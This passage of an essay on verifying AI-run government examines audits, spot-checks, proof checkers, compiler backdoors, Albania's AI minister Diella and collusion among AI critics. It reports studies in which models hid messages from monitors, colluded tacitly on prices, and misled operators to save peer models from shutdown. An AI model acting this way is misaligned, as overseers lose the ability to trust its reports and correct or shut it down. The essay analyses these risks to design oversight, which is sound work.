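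The flood plan is a single decision, so it has no error rate to estimate. A government could spot-check the small decisions and measurements behind it, such as 5,000 valuations of individual houses or readings from several hundred rain gauges. Good results would make the starting facts more credible, but they wouldn't check the choice of where to build the embankments.

Sampling also depends on reviewers' ability to recognise faults. If a fraction p of decisions are faulty and reviewers recognise a fraction d of the faults they see, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of m decisions is 1 − (1 − pd)^m. With 0.3 percent of decisions faulty and a sample of 1,000, reviewers who recognise half the faults have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 95 percent for reviewers who recognise them all. Reviewers who recognise none will report a perfect record however many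 decisions they examine. Auditors can estimate d by planting known faults in the sample, though the faults they know how to plant are probably the easier ones to spot.

Blind reviewers will also count some of the AI system's best decisions as errors if it assesses a rare illness more accurately than they do, and a ministry that acts on their figures will then make the system worse. Auditors could help settle such disagreements by following the claimants in disputed cases for two years and checking how many of those the system classified as fit for work were able to hold a job. Two years is a long time for a new claimant to wait, so the ministry should probably pay her in the meantime.

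## Who verifies the verifiers

Each of these designs relies on a final verifier, such as an auditor, the judge of an AI debate or the doctor who re-examines sampled claims. A citizen can ask why she should believe that doctor, and then why she should believe whoever checks the doctor's work. The chain of verifiers must go on forever, loop back to a verifier already in it, or stop at something people accept without a further check. Ancient Greek sceptics used the same three options to argue that nobody can fully justify a belief. A government needs less than full justification, so its chain may stop at something people have good reason to accept.

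More levels of supervision don't provide that reason. If one person can supervise ten others, 1,000 benefit officials need 100 supervisors, those 100 need ten, and those ten need one. That is only 1,111 people, but the whole system still depends on the one at the top.

Extra levels also add little if each examines only the level below. Suppose a verifier misses a faulty step in the flood plan 10 percent of the time. If three verifiers independently examine the step itself, all three will miss it only one time in 1,000. If the second only checks that the first followed the manual, and the third checks the same about the second, the chance of missing the error stays close to 10 percent, because a verifier can follow the manual and still miss it. The back-checks in Gujarat were useful because the technicians measured the smoke again.

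### Guardians who guard one another

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) treats this as a question about enforcing rules. He divides each person's possible actions into legal and illegal ones, and enforcement succeeds if the illegal ones are less attractive. He rejects the idea that well-designed rules enforce themselves, because even if nobody could gain by switching to another legal action, someone might still gain from an illegal one, such as bribery.

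If every guardian needs a guardian, the regress never ends, and Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But he observes that people enforce many rules reasonably well, and gives several reasons. Some rules need no guardian because a device enforces them, such as the spikes at a car park exit. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or status to discourage it in others. He thinks such people exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

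Elections can end the regress even without intervenors. If officials and their elected supervisors are both corrupt, voters can act as a third level of guardians and remove the supervisors. The officials at the bottom also guard the voters, so the chain becomes a loop. Hurwicz describes a smaller loop of three guards. The first protects the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Hurwicz says the loop works if being watched makes a guard truthful.

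That condition is demanding. Suppose each guard can take a bribe of $10,000, and would lose a job worth $100,000 if a colleague reported it. An honest colleague notices and reports half of all bribes, so taking one costs a guard $50,000 on average, and no guard has a reason to do it. But if the colleague is corrupt and reports nothing, the expected cost is zero and every guard does better by taking the money. The same loop can therefore stay honest or stay corrupt. Hurwicz makes a similar point about law-abiding people surrounded by rule-breakers. An election or an intervenor might move the loop from one state to the other, but the guards have no reason to change it themselves.

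Hurwicz was writing about guardians' motives, and the guardians he describes can generally recognize misconduct. An honest, well-motivated auditor may still be unable to tell whether an AI government's rationale is sound. Voters could remove a minister over a bad flood plan, but the storm that exposes its flaws may come 30 years after the minister retires.

### Places where a chain can stop

Some checks are simple enough for anyone to repeat, and though most people never will, they can rely on those who might. Suppose the ministry publishes a calculation from the flood plan, and 50 newspapers, universities and opposition groups could each repeat it. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 99.5 percent. If nobody reports an error for a year, a citizen has good reason to accept the result without knowing any of the 50. She has much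 less reason if the ministry withholds the data, or if the calculation needs a computer that only the ministry can afford.

State auditors review one another. In 2005, an international team led by Canada's audit office examined the work of the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Foreign auditors know the job and don't depend on the same parliament for their budget. But mutual review worked badly among American accounting firms, which used to inspect each other's quality controls. Deloitte approved Arthur Andersen's controls shortly before Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of the energy company Enron. Each big firm had a reason to be lenient because it knew that a rival would one day review it.

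Congress replaced that arrangement with a public regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This was probably an improvement, but the regulator needed safeguards too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and revised the paperwork for those audits.

Opposed interests can make a result believable even if nobody involved is trustworthy. Rival parties send observers to many vote counts, and a voter who distrusts both parties can still accept the count because each would gain by exposing the other's fraud. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up through several levels of supervisors. Higher judicial officials eventually arranged a sting, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. This kind of check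 fails when the opponents want the same thing, for example if rival parties both want to hide their donors. AI verifiers may also cooperate when they are supposed to compete.

A lottery can end an argument about favouritism if people can confirm that it was fair. Colorado audits its elections by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. Officials roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit number, and a published formula uses it to select the ballots. Anyone who watched the dice can repeat the calculation. A draw inside a closed machine is much less convincing. Eddie Tipton, the head of information security at an American lottery association, secretly added code that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates, and won several jackpots with his associates before investigators caught him.

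Predictions can also end a chain if someone records them before the outcome is known. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments and supplements, all funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register in advance which result they would measure. Other changes over the period may have contributed, but registration made it much harder to look through the data and report whichever result came out well.

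A ministry could use registered predictions even for a flood plan whose main test is decades away. It could publish predictions of how far each embankment will settle in its first two years, what the work will cost, and how high the river will rise at each gauge in an ordinary winter storm. Anyone could compare these numbers with measurements. Failed predictions would be a good reason to reopen the plan, but successful ones would be weaker evidence of how it would perform in an extreme storm. The ministry might also choose easy predictions, so the critic or the auditors should choose some of them.

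### The best case: machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians rely on more results than any one of them could check, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". One answer is Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013 in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks.

To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or an AI system states it in the language's exact notation and supplies a proof in which every step follows fixed rules. For example, if earlier lines establish A and "if A then B", the next line may state B. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. Subramanian (2026) describes this in *Lean* as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. The kernel doesn't need to find the proof, and its check doesn't depend on who wrote it. A very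 capable AI system can therefore spend weeks searching for an argument no person would have thought of, and a much simpler program can check the result.

In November 2026 this method let mathematicians check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They had to trust the checker, but not the AI system. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains how Lean's developers address the risk of a faulty checker. Authors can export a proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that the checkers won't all share the same bug. This had worked well for years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and there was a short spike in the number found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding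 a proof. Breitner had not seen one try without being asked to.

The developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and 36 now take part in a public comparison. Breitner also wrote one called con-leche, which is formally verified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that it works correctly. People used it to check the Riemann proof. A sceptic can still ask who checked the proof about the checker, but each link in this regress is smaller and more people can examine it. Some assumption always remains, because the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent logical system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Assuming the consistency of a system that mathematicians have used for decades seems much better than taking the word of an audit office.

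A proof checker can't confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-generated code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had done these systematically. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result, the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

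Misleading definitions are harder to notice. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* gives seven tiny files that all pass Lean's ordinary build. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another treats 1 as prime. Stricter automated checks expose the tricks that use an extra assumption or skip the kernel. But three files pass every automated check, including one by a separate checker, because they change what the symbols mean. If "5" means 4, the proof that 2 + 2 = 5 is valid, and only a person who reads the definitions will see the problem.

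Reading a mathematical statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes about one line once its functions are defined. Mathematicians already agree on what the words in that line mean, and they can compare it with their textbooks.

### What policy lacks

Suppose the flood plan comes with a machine-checked proof that "no more than 1 percent of households will flood in the design storm". A citizen would have to find out whether "household" includes people living in caravans, whether 20 centimetres of water counts as a flood, and which storm the engineers designed for. Residents would disagree about the right definitions, and they couldn't look up the answer in a textbook. A ministry could make the plan look better by excluding caravans from the definition of "household", and the proof would still pass the machine check.

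A proof of an AI government's justification, like a probabilistically checkable proof, would leave the starting facts and the forecasts of human behaviour unchecked. There are also no accepted rules for deciding how many old houses are worth one new hospital. At most, the proof could show that the conclusion follows if people accept the definitions, measurements and forecasts.

Machine-checked proofs can still be useful, especially for benefits decisions. In 2021, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko reported that they had found a bug in the official software for French family benefits while translating the rules into Catala, a programming language they designed for law. An AI administration could be required to prove that each disability decision follows from the written rules and the recorded facts. An independent checker could then test every decision, even at a million a year, and people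 would have to check the translation of the rules only once, unless parliament changed the rules. But if the file wrongly records that a claimant walked 300 metres, the checker will approve a refusal based on that error. It will also approve a refusal that depends on the system's own interpretation of a word like "reasonable" in the rules.

### Trusting the tools

Every check that uses a computer depends on software that somebody else wrote. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how far that dependence goes in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He changed a compiler, the program that translates source code, which people read, into machine code, which computers run. Whenever the changed compiler translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so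 he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes into any new version of itself that it translated. He then deleted both from the source code. The source code of both programs now showed no sign of the changes, but every new compiler still contained them.

Thompson's compiler inserted a backdoor that did not appear in the source code. If an AI administration wrote the software that its auditors used, it could hide a backdoor in the same way, and the auditors could read every line of the source code without finding it.

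The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a remedy that compares tools from independent builders. To test a suspect compiler for which the source code is available, an investigator does the following:

1. She translates the suspect's source code with a compiler from an unrelated team. This produces a new compiler, which should behave as the source code says.
2. She uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
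3. She compares the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces when it translates its own source.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the two results should be identical, because two compilers that behave the same way have translated the same text. A hidden addition like Thompson's would show up as a difference. The unrelated compiler can be slow or badly written, as long as it translates this program correctly and doesn't contain the same trick. To avoid detection, an attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers. Lean's many checkers are based on a similar idea, and an audit office could ask unrelated suppliers for two versions of its sampling and testing software.

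Wheeler's method ends with a person reading the source code, so it can't be extended to an AI model. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read them as they would a program. If two laboratories managed to train exactly the same model from the same data, the match would suggest that nobody had interfered with the training run, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned.

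Auditors can at least confirm which model wrote a letter. Cryptographic proofs can do this without revealing the model, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs up to 15 extra minutes for each token (a word or part of one) from a medium-sized model. At that rate, a 400-token refusal letter could take 100 hours. The paper proposes spot-checks instead. As the model runs, the company operating it records the intermediate results at several points and sends the client a hash of each, so that the company can't change them afterwards. The client later picks a section of the calculation, and a part of a processor that the company can't tamper with repeats that section and compares the result with the record.

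If the operator had used a different model throughout, almost any such check should reveal it. If the operator had altered only one section in 20, an auditor who checked one random section in each of 100 letters would have about a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one altered section. The model stays secret, which would remove one excuse for keeping auditors out.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the client to trust the protected hardware and the hash of the original model that the supplier published. A citizen's chain of verification would therefore end partly with a chip manufacturer. That is better than ending with the ministry, since the manufacturer has many other customers and little interest in any one disability claim. But a foreign government might have some influence over the manufacturer.

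### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian government appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported Prime Minister Edi Rama's promise that Diella would oversee all public procurement contracts, be immune to bribes and deliver tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Although an AI system has no use for money, the people who build it, run it and supply its data can still be bribed. In Diella's case, those people include staff at the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed it.

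Prosecutors accuse senior officials at that agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) described the investigation as still open in September. So the case doesn't show that anyone has tampered with Diella, or that the accused are guilty.

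Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him so that he would withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Losing bidders are natural verifiers because they know the business and want to find faults. If the suspicion is correct, the threat was meant to stop this kind of check, and a bribe-proof AI minister would not have prevented it.

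Diella still holds the title. In November 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition deputies to the decrees that created the post, as Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported. The court found that the provisions neither laid down general rules nor created a new ministry. Diella has presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*, but there is little sign that it decides tenders. Rama has said only that it will eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, sets autumn of the following year as the target for any use of AI in procurement.

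The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, though IntelliNews found that it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. At present, the only assurance seems to be the word of the government that appointed Diella. Before Diella evaluates any bids, Albanians need to know who will audit it, whether those auditors will be independent of AKSHI, and whether losing bidders will see the reasons and records.

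### Where each design's chain ends

| Design | Where the chain can stop | What a citizen still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Expert audit bodies | Measurements and test cases that another team can repeat; otherwise, the opinion of fellow auditors and of the parliament they report to | That the auditors saw the system in actual use, and that evidence they can't publish supports their findings |
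| AI critics | A human ruling on one published step | That the critic looked hard for the worst flaw, and that the starting facts are right |
| Citizen assemblies | A public lottery and, on questions of value, the members' own considered judgment | That the briefing was fair, and that the experts the members believed were right |
| Spot-checks | A sealed list, a public draw and arithmetic that anyone can repeat | That the list is complete, and that reviewers recognise a fault when they see one |

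Audits of the disability system can be checked without relying on another official verifier, because outsiders can repeat the tests. If auditors report that a letter from a welfare-rights adviser turns refusals into awards, a university could repeat the test on invented files. An audit of the flood plan's reasoning would be harder to check because it would rest much more on professional opinion. Secret evidence is a problem for both audits. A parliament could reduce this problem by letting a reviewer chosen by the opposition read whatever the auditors had to leave out and say publicly whether it supports the report. Citizens would then rely on an opponent of the government as well as on an office that the government funds.

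An objection from an AI critic is easy to trust, because anyone can examine the step it names. A lack of objections is much harder to interpret. The plan may be sound, or the critic may not have been capable enough to find an error or may not have tried. The government could publish the rationale and offer a large prize to anyone, human or machine, who finds an error that changes the recommendation. If the prize goes unclaimed for a year, that is some evidence that the plan is sound, though it could still contain errors that nobody can find. The evidence is stronger if several outside groups have the computing power to search a million steps.

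Whether an assembly's verdict needs a further verifier depends on the kind of question. If the members conclude that ranking districts by property value is unacceptable, no higher expert can tell them their values are wrong. A citizen may disagree, but she only needs evidence that the lottery was fair and that members heard both sides, not another body to verify the verdict. Courts must still protect minorities, since a representative panel can be unjust. On engineering questions, the members are like Goldman's novice, who must decide which of two experts to trust, so verification depends again on the auditors.

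Spot-checks are the easiest of the four for the public to verify, at least as far as the draw. If claimants hold receipts for their applications, thousands of them can each check their own entry on the sealed list, and the ministry can't know in advance who will look. The review is harder to verify because it depends on what the reviewer counts as a fault, and reviewers can be too lenient, as they were at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. Publishing a few hundred reviewed cases each year, with the names removed, would let doctors, lawyers and claimants' groups apply their own standards and see how often they disagreed with the reviewers. Some details, such as a rare illness, might still identify a claimant and would have to be left out, so readers would again have to trust whoever chose what to omit.

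## Collusion and shared errors among AI systems

An AI critic might raise no objection to a faulty flood plan for three reasons. It may have exchanged messages with the planning system and agreed not to object, which is explicit collusion. The two systems may also cooperate without exchanging messages, because each has learned that it does better when it is lenient with the other. Economists call this tacit collusion, as when two petrol stations on the same road match each other's high prices although their owners have never discussed them. The third possibility is correlated error, which requires no cooperation. The critic may have searched as hard as it could and missed the fault because it has the same blind spot as the planning system.

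Collusion and shared errors need different remedies. A bonus for valid objections could break up tacit collusion, but it can't help a critic that is unable to detect the fault. A second critic with different training might detect the fault, but it won't report it if it is also colluding.

### Why an observer may not know which it is

In all three cases, the public sees a faulty plan and no objection. Explicit collusion could leave messages for auditors to find, but Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, cite research in which language models hid information in ordinary-looking text. They also warn that systems trained on the same data may behave so similarly that they look coordinated when they aren't.

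Tacit collusion may leave no trace. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents tended to keep prices above the competitive level, even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could steer the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another AI model that read the agents' reasoning could not detect the difference.

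The paper acknowledges the objection that simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. Pricing agents also obviously benefit from colluding, because high prices raise every firm's profits, while a critic and a planning system may have no comparable shared benefit. But the experiment is a good reason not to rely on reading what AI systems write to detect collusion.

Auditors could test a critic AI by planting the same fault in two plans, one from the official planning system and one that appears to come from an unknown engineer. A critic that finds the fault only in the engineer's plan is probably sparing the planning system. If it misses the fault in both plans, it probably can't detect faults of that kind. This test wouldn't distinguish explicit from tacit collusion, but it would help auditors decide whether to change the critic's incentives or look for a better critic.

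### The inspector and the worker

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) gives a simple model of how supervision fails when people make secret deals. A principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one of his examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an inspector examines a sample. The employer sees only that the parts have arrived.

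If the inspector and the worker can't make secret deals, the employer can simply pay the inspector a fixed wage, so he gains nothing by lying, and pay the worker less when the inspector reports faults. Hidden payments undermine this arrangement. If a bad report would cost the worker $500, he would pay up to $500 for a good one, and an inspector on a fixed wage would gain by accepting $50. To prevent the deal, the employer must reward the inspector for reporting faults by at least as much as the worker would pay for silence, which here means a bonus of $500.

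If the inspector can invent faults, a bonus of that size lets him collect $500 for condemning good parts. In Tirole's 1986 version of the model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. Similarly, an AI critic in a cross-examination can keep quiet about a faulty step in the flood plan but can't easily invent one, because a person checks the step it names. A government can therefore offer a large reward for valid objections without attracting many false ones.

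The employer can do better if she eventually learns how good the parts were, because she can then tie the inspector's pay to their quality. Officials could reward a critic of disability decisions in a similar way, since appeals and medical re-examinations would show within months or years which refusals it should have challenged. For the flood plan, they might have to wait decades for such evidence. In Tirole's starkest example, where the employer observes only delivery, hidden payments make the inspector useless, and the employer would do better not to hire one.

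In this model, using large penalties to make up for rare spot-checks gives ministries a reason to offer large bribes. If reviewers check one claim in 1,000, the penalty must be at least 999 times the gain, and a ministry facing that penalty would have reason to offer the reviewer almost as much to overlook the case. More frequent checks allow a smaller penalty, which reduces the possible bribe. Tirole concluded more generally that the risk of secret deals limits the rewards and penalties an organisation can use.

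Tirole also thought that most hidden rewards in practice were not money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, so managers struggled to learn what was happening on the shop floor. People who work together for years can return a favour in many ways. Tirole saw this as one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post.

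### What AI systems could offer one another

Training could reward an AI critic for staying silent, much as a bribe would. If developers train the critic and the planning system together and reward both whenever the ministry adopts a plan, the critic will learn to let plans pass. If the two systems take turns as planner and critic, each may learn that leniency in one round brings leniency in the next. The debate method is meant to prevent such collusion by making one side's gain equal the other's loss, so that the two cannot both benefit.

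But that rule covers only the rewards that developers give. The planning system and the critic might both have acquired some other aim in training, such as keeping AI in charge of planning. Both would then benefit if the critic stayed silent, even though it would lose points in the debate, and the planning system wouldn't need to offer it anything. To get the critic to report, the government would have to offer a reward that mattered more to the critic than the shared aim, and nobody knows how to measure that.

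Some experiments suggest that AI models may protect one another without being rewarded for it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tested eight models from several developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model but never told it to protect that model. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to save the other model from shutdown, for example by giving misleading information. They did so even for models they recognised as uncooperative, and more often for cooperative ones, up to 99 percent of the time.

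According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may be imitating loyalty they learned from human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps something like "AI solidarity". The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. The 99 percent figure is the highest rate, not a typical one, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, an AI auditor would face a similar choice if its report could lead a ministry to switch off the disability system.

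A ministry could reduce this risk by not telling the critic which system wrote a rationale or what would happen to that system if the critic found a fault, though the critic might still recognise the system's style. The ministry would also have to monitor the companies that supply the planners and critics, because they can reward each other with contracts and discounts.

### Would capable systems collude?

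The engineer Eric Drexler thinks designers can make collusion very hard to sustain, even among AI systems far more capable than people. He made the argument in a 2019 report and restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In his view, collusion is easiest in these conditions:

- only a few systems have to take part;
- the deal survives if one of them drops out;
- they have similar histories and aims;
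- they can communicate freely;
- they meet repeatedly and can see what the others did;
- they all know that these conditions hold.

A government can make collusion harder by commissioning many critics with different training and opposed aims, giving each a narrow task, and restricting what they can send to one another. It can also use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier cases, so that no critic can reward another for its silence in an earlier case. Collusion then fails if even one critic reports the fault. Drexler points out that designers have good reasons to do most of this anyway, because varied proposals and critics produce better answers.

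Suppose ten critics can all see a fault in the flood plan, and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it despite some reason to stay silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is less than 3 percent. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, that chance is 70 percent.

Sceptics reply that very capable systems wouldn't need to communicate to collude. Two copies of a model that face the same choice will probably decide the same way, so each can expect that if it stays silent, the other will too. Closely related models, or any systems that predict one another well, might do the same. If they all prefer the result of mutual silence, they have a reason to look for ways to reach it, and less capable human designers may not foresee those ways. People couldn't easily join such an arrangement, because they can't predict the systems as well as the systems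 predict one another.

Drexler's supporters can answer that AI systems with different aims have no more reason to side with one another than with the people who run them. If people replace systems that deceive them, each system also has an interest in being the first to report the deception. The sceptics' argument holds only if the systems care about something beyond the case in front of them, and a critic that examines one step and keeps no memory of it may have no such concern. Neither side has proved its case, but the little experimental evidence available favours variety. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less.

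Drexler's argument that collusion can be prevented is much weaker for a debate between two copies of one model. Only two systems have to cooperate, they are as similar as possible, and each sees every move the other makes. Using the same model for both sides keeps them equally strong but gives up most of the protections he recommends. Even for larger groups, his plan depends on finding systems that really differ, and measurements of AI systems' errors suggest this will be difficult.

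### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Judges who tend to be wrong in the same cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. Let n be the number of judges and r the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they are always wrong in the same cases. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance, a measure of random error, by n. When the errors are correlated, the average still has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judge's variance. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

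n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine critics with r = 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent critics. Adding more hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven model families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8 percent). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions.

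Some of those shared errors may be defensible, because a third of the questions were ones on which people disagreed most. However, question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Human annotators were also more independent than the models, equivalent to about 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of questions Kohli used. Better ways of combining the models' votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy, even with access to the right answers.

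Other studies found similar figures on different tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had AI judges pick the better of two responses, using both small open models and some of the most capable commercial ones.

| Study and panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
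|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The result for the three leading models is the most worrying, because a government would presumably want the best critics available. The models came from rival companies and were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had already found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors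 in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

The effective number of judges shouldn't be the only consideration in choosing a panel. The three leading models were worth only 1.4 judges, but their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel of eleven. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety. The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 AI judges was worth about two independent votes when scored on right and wrong answers, but between 2.3 and 6.5 people when scored on how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion. Careful selection can help, since replacing one or two members of a smaller panel made it more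 diverse without making it less accurate.

Discussion among AI judges seems less promising. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that juries of three small models were only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, and that debate made the judges less accurate.

### Accuracy and independence

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a more independent critic may make little difference. If two systems are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation of their errors, the probability that both are wrong in the same case is:

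p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the disability system decides 5 percent of a million claims wrongly, and an AI critic deciding the same claims on its own would also get 5 percent wrong. If their errors were independent, the critic would agree with 2,500 wrong decisions. At a correlation of 0.5, it would agree with 26,250, more than half of the system's 50,000 errors. A critic from another developer might lower the correlation to 0.4, which would leave 21,500 errors undetected. A critic that got only 2 percent of claims wrong would leave about 16,300 undetected, even at a correlation of 0.5.

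Gorbett and colleagues found this pattern in 15 open models by reading the models' internal activity to see which claims they treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading that activity, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

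Evidence is mixed on whether using models from rival developers reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and only 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among models from one company. They got more independence by combining leading models with small ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. However, the small models were wrong much more often, so they can't simply replace the leading models as critics.

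Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. On one decision model's most confident errors, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. The human raters may have followed conventions that none of the models knew, which would explain some of this agreement.

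A rival developer's critic should also help against collusion, because its owner may profit from exposing a competitor. This incentive may do little to reduce correlated error, and it isn't a complete safeguard against collusion, since both companies may want governments to keep trusting AI.

### Remedies and their obstacles

Idowu and colleagues review five ways human institutions fight collusion, and ask how each might work for AI systems. The most familiar is punishment. Developers can penalise collusion in training, and operators can cut off a system's access to tools or exclude it from further work. In one simulated market, a large enough penalty on high prices reduced collusion almost to zero. But investigators may not be able to tell which system, or which part of its training, produced the collusion. A developer can also change a banned model slightly and offer it under a new name.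 A government could partly avoid both problems by fining the supplier, provided the law specifies who is responsible when two suppliers' systems collude.

Competition authorities often learn of secret deals by offering leniency to the first company that confesses. The truck maker MAN revealed a European price-fixing cartel this way and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A ministry could promise to keep the first AI system that reports a deal and replace the others. This fails for tacit collusion if the systems have no internal record of cooperating, because they have nothing to confess. Systems might also accuse rivals falsely, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. The ministry should therefore reward only reports that people can verify, such as one identifying a fault that the accused critic failed to mention.

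AI systems are easier to monitor than people in one respect, because operators can record every message and action. Idowu and colleagues suggest random audits in which investigators replay a case with communication cut off and check whether the systems' actions still match. If two critics' actions still match, the cause may be shared training data rather than collusion. Auditors would also need AI monitors to review so many records, and those monitors might share the critics' blind spots or learn to overlook what the critics do.

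Structural separation is meant to prevent collusion. Designers can limit messages to a fixed format, change which systems work together, and give each system different information. This resembles Drexler's proposal, but it can make errors in the flood plan harder to find. If each critic sees only one part of the rationale, none may notice that the rainfall estimate in one chapter contradicts the river levels in another. Separation can also make leniency and monitoring less effective, because a system that sees very little has little to report, and the evidence of a deal may be scattered across many sets of records.

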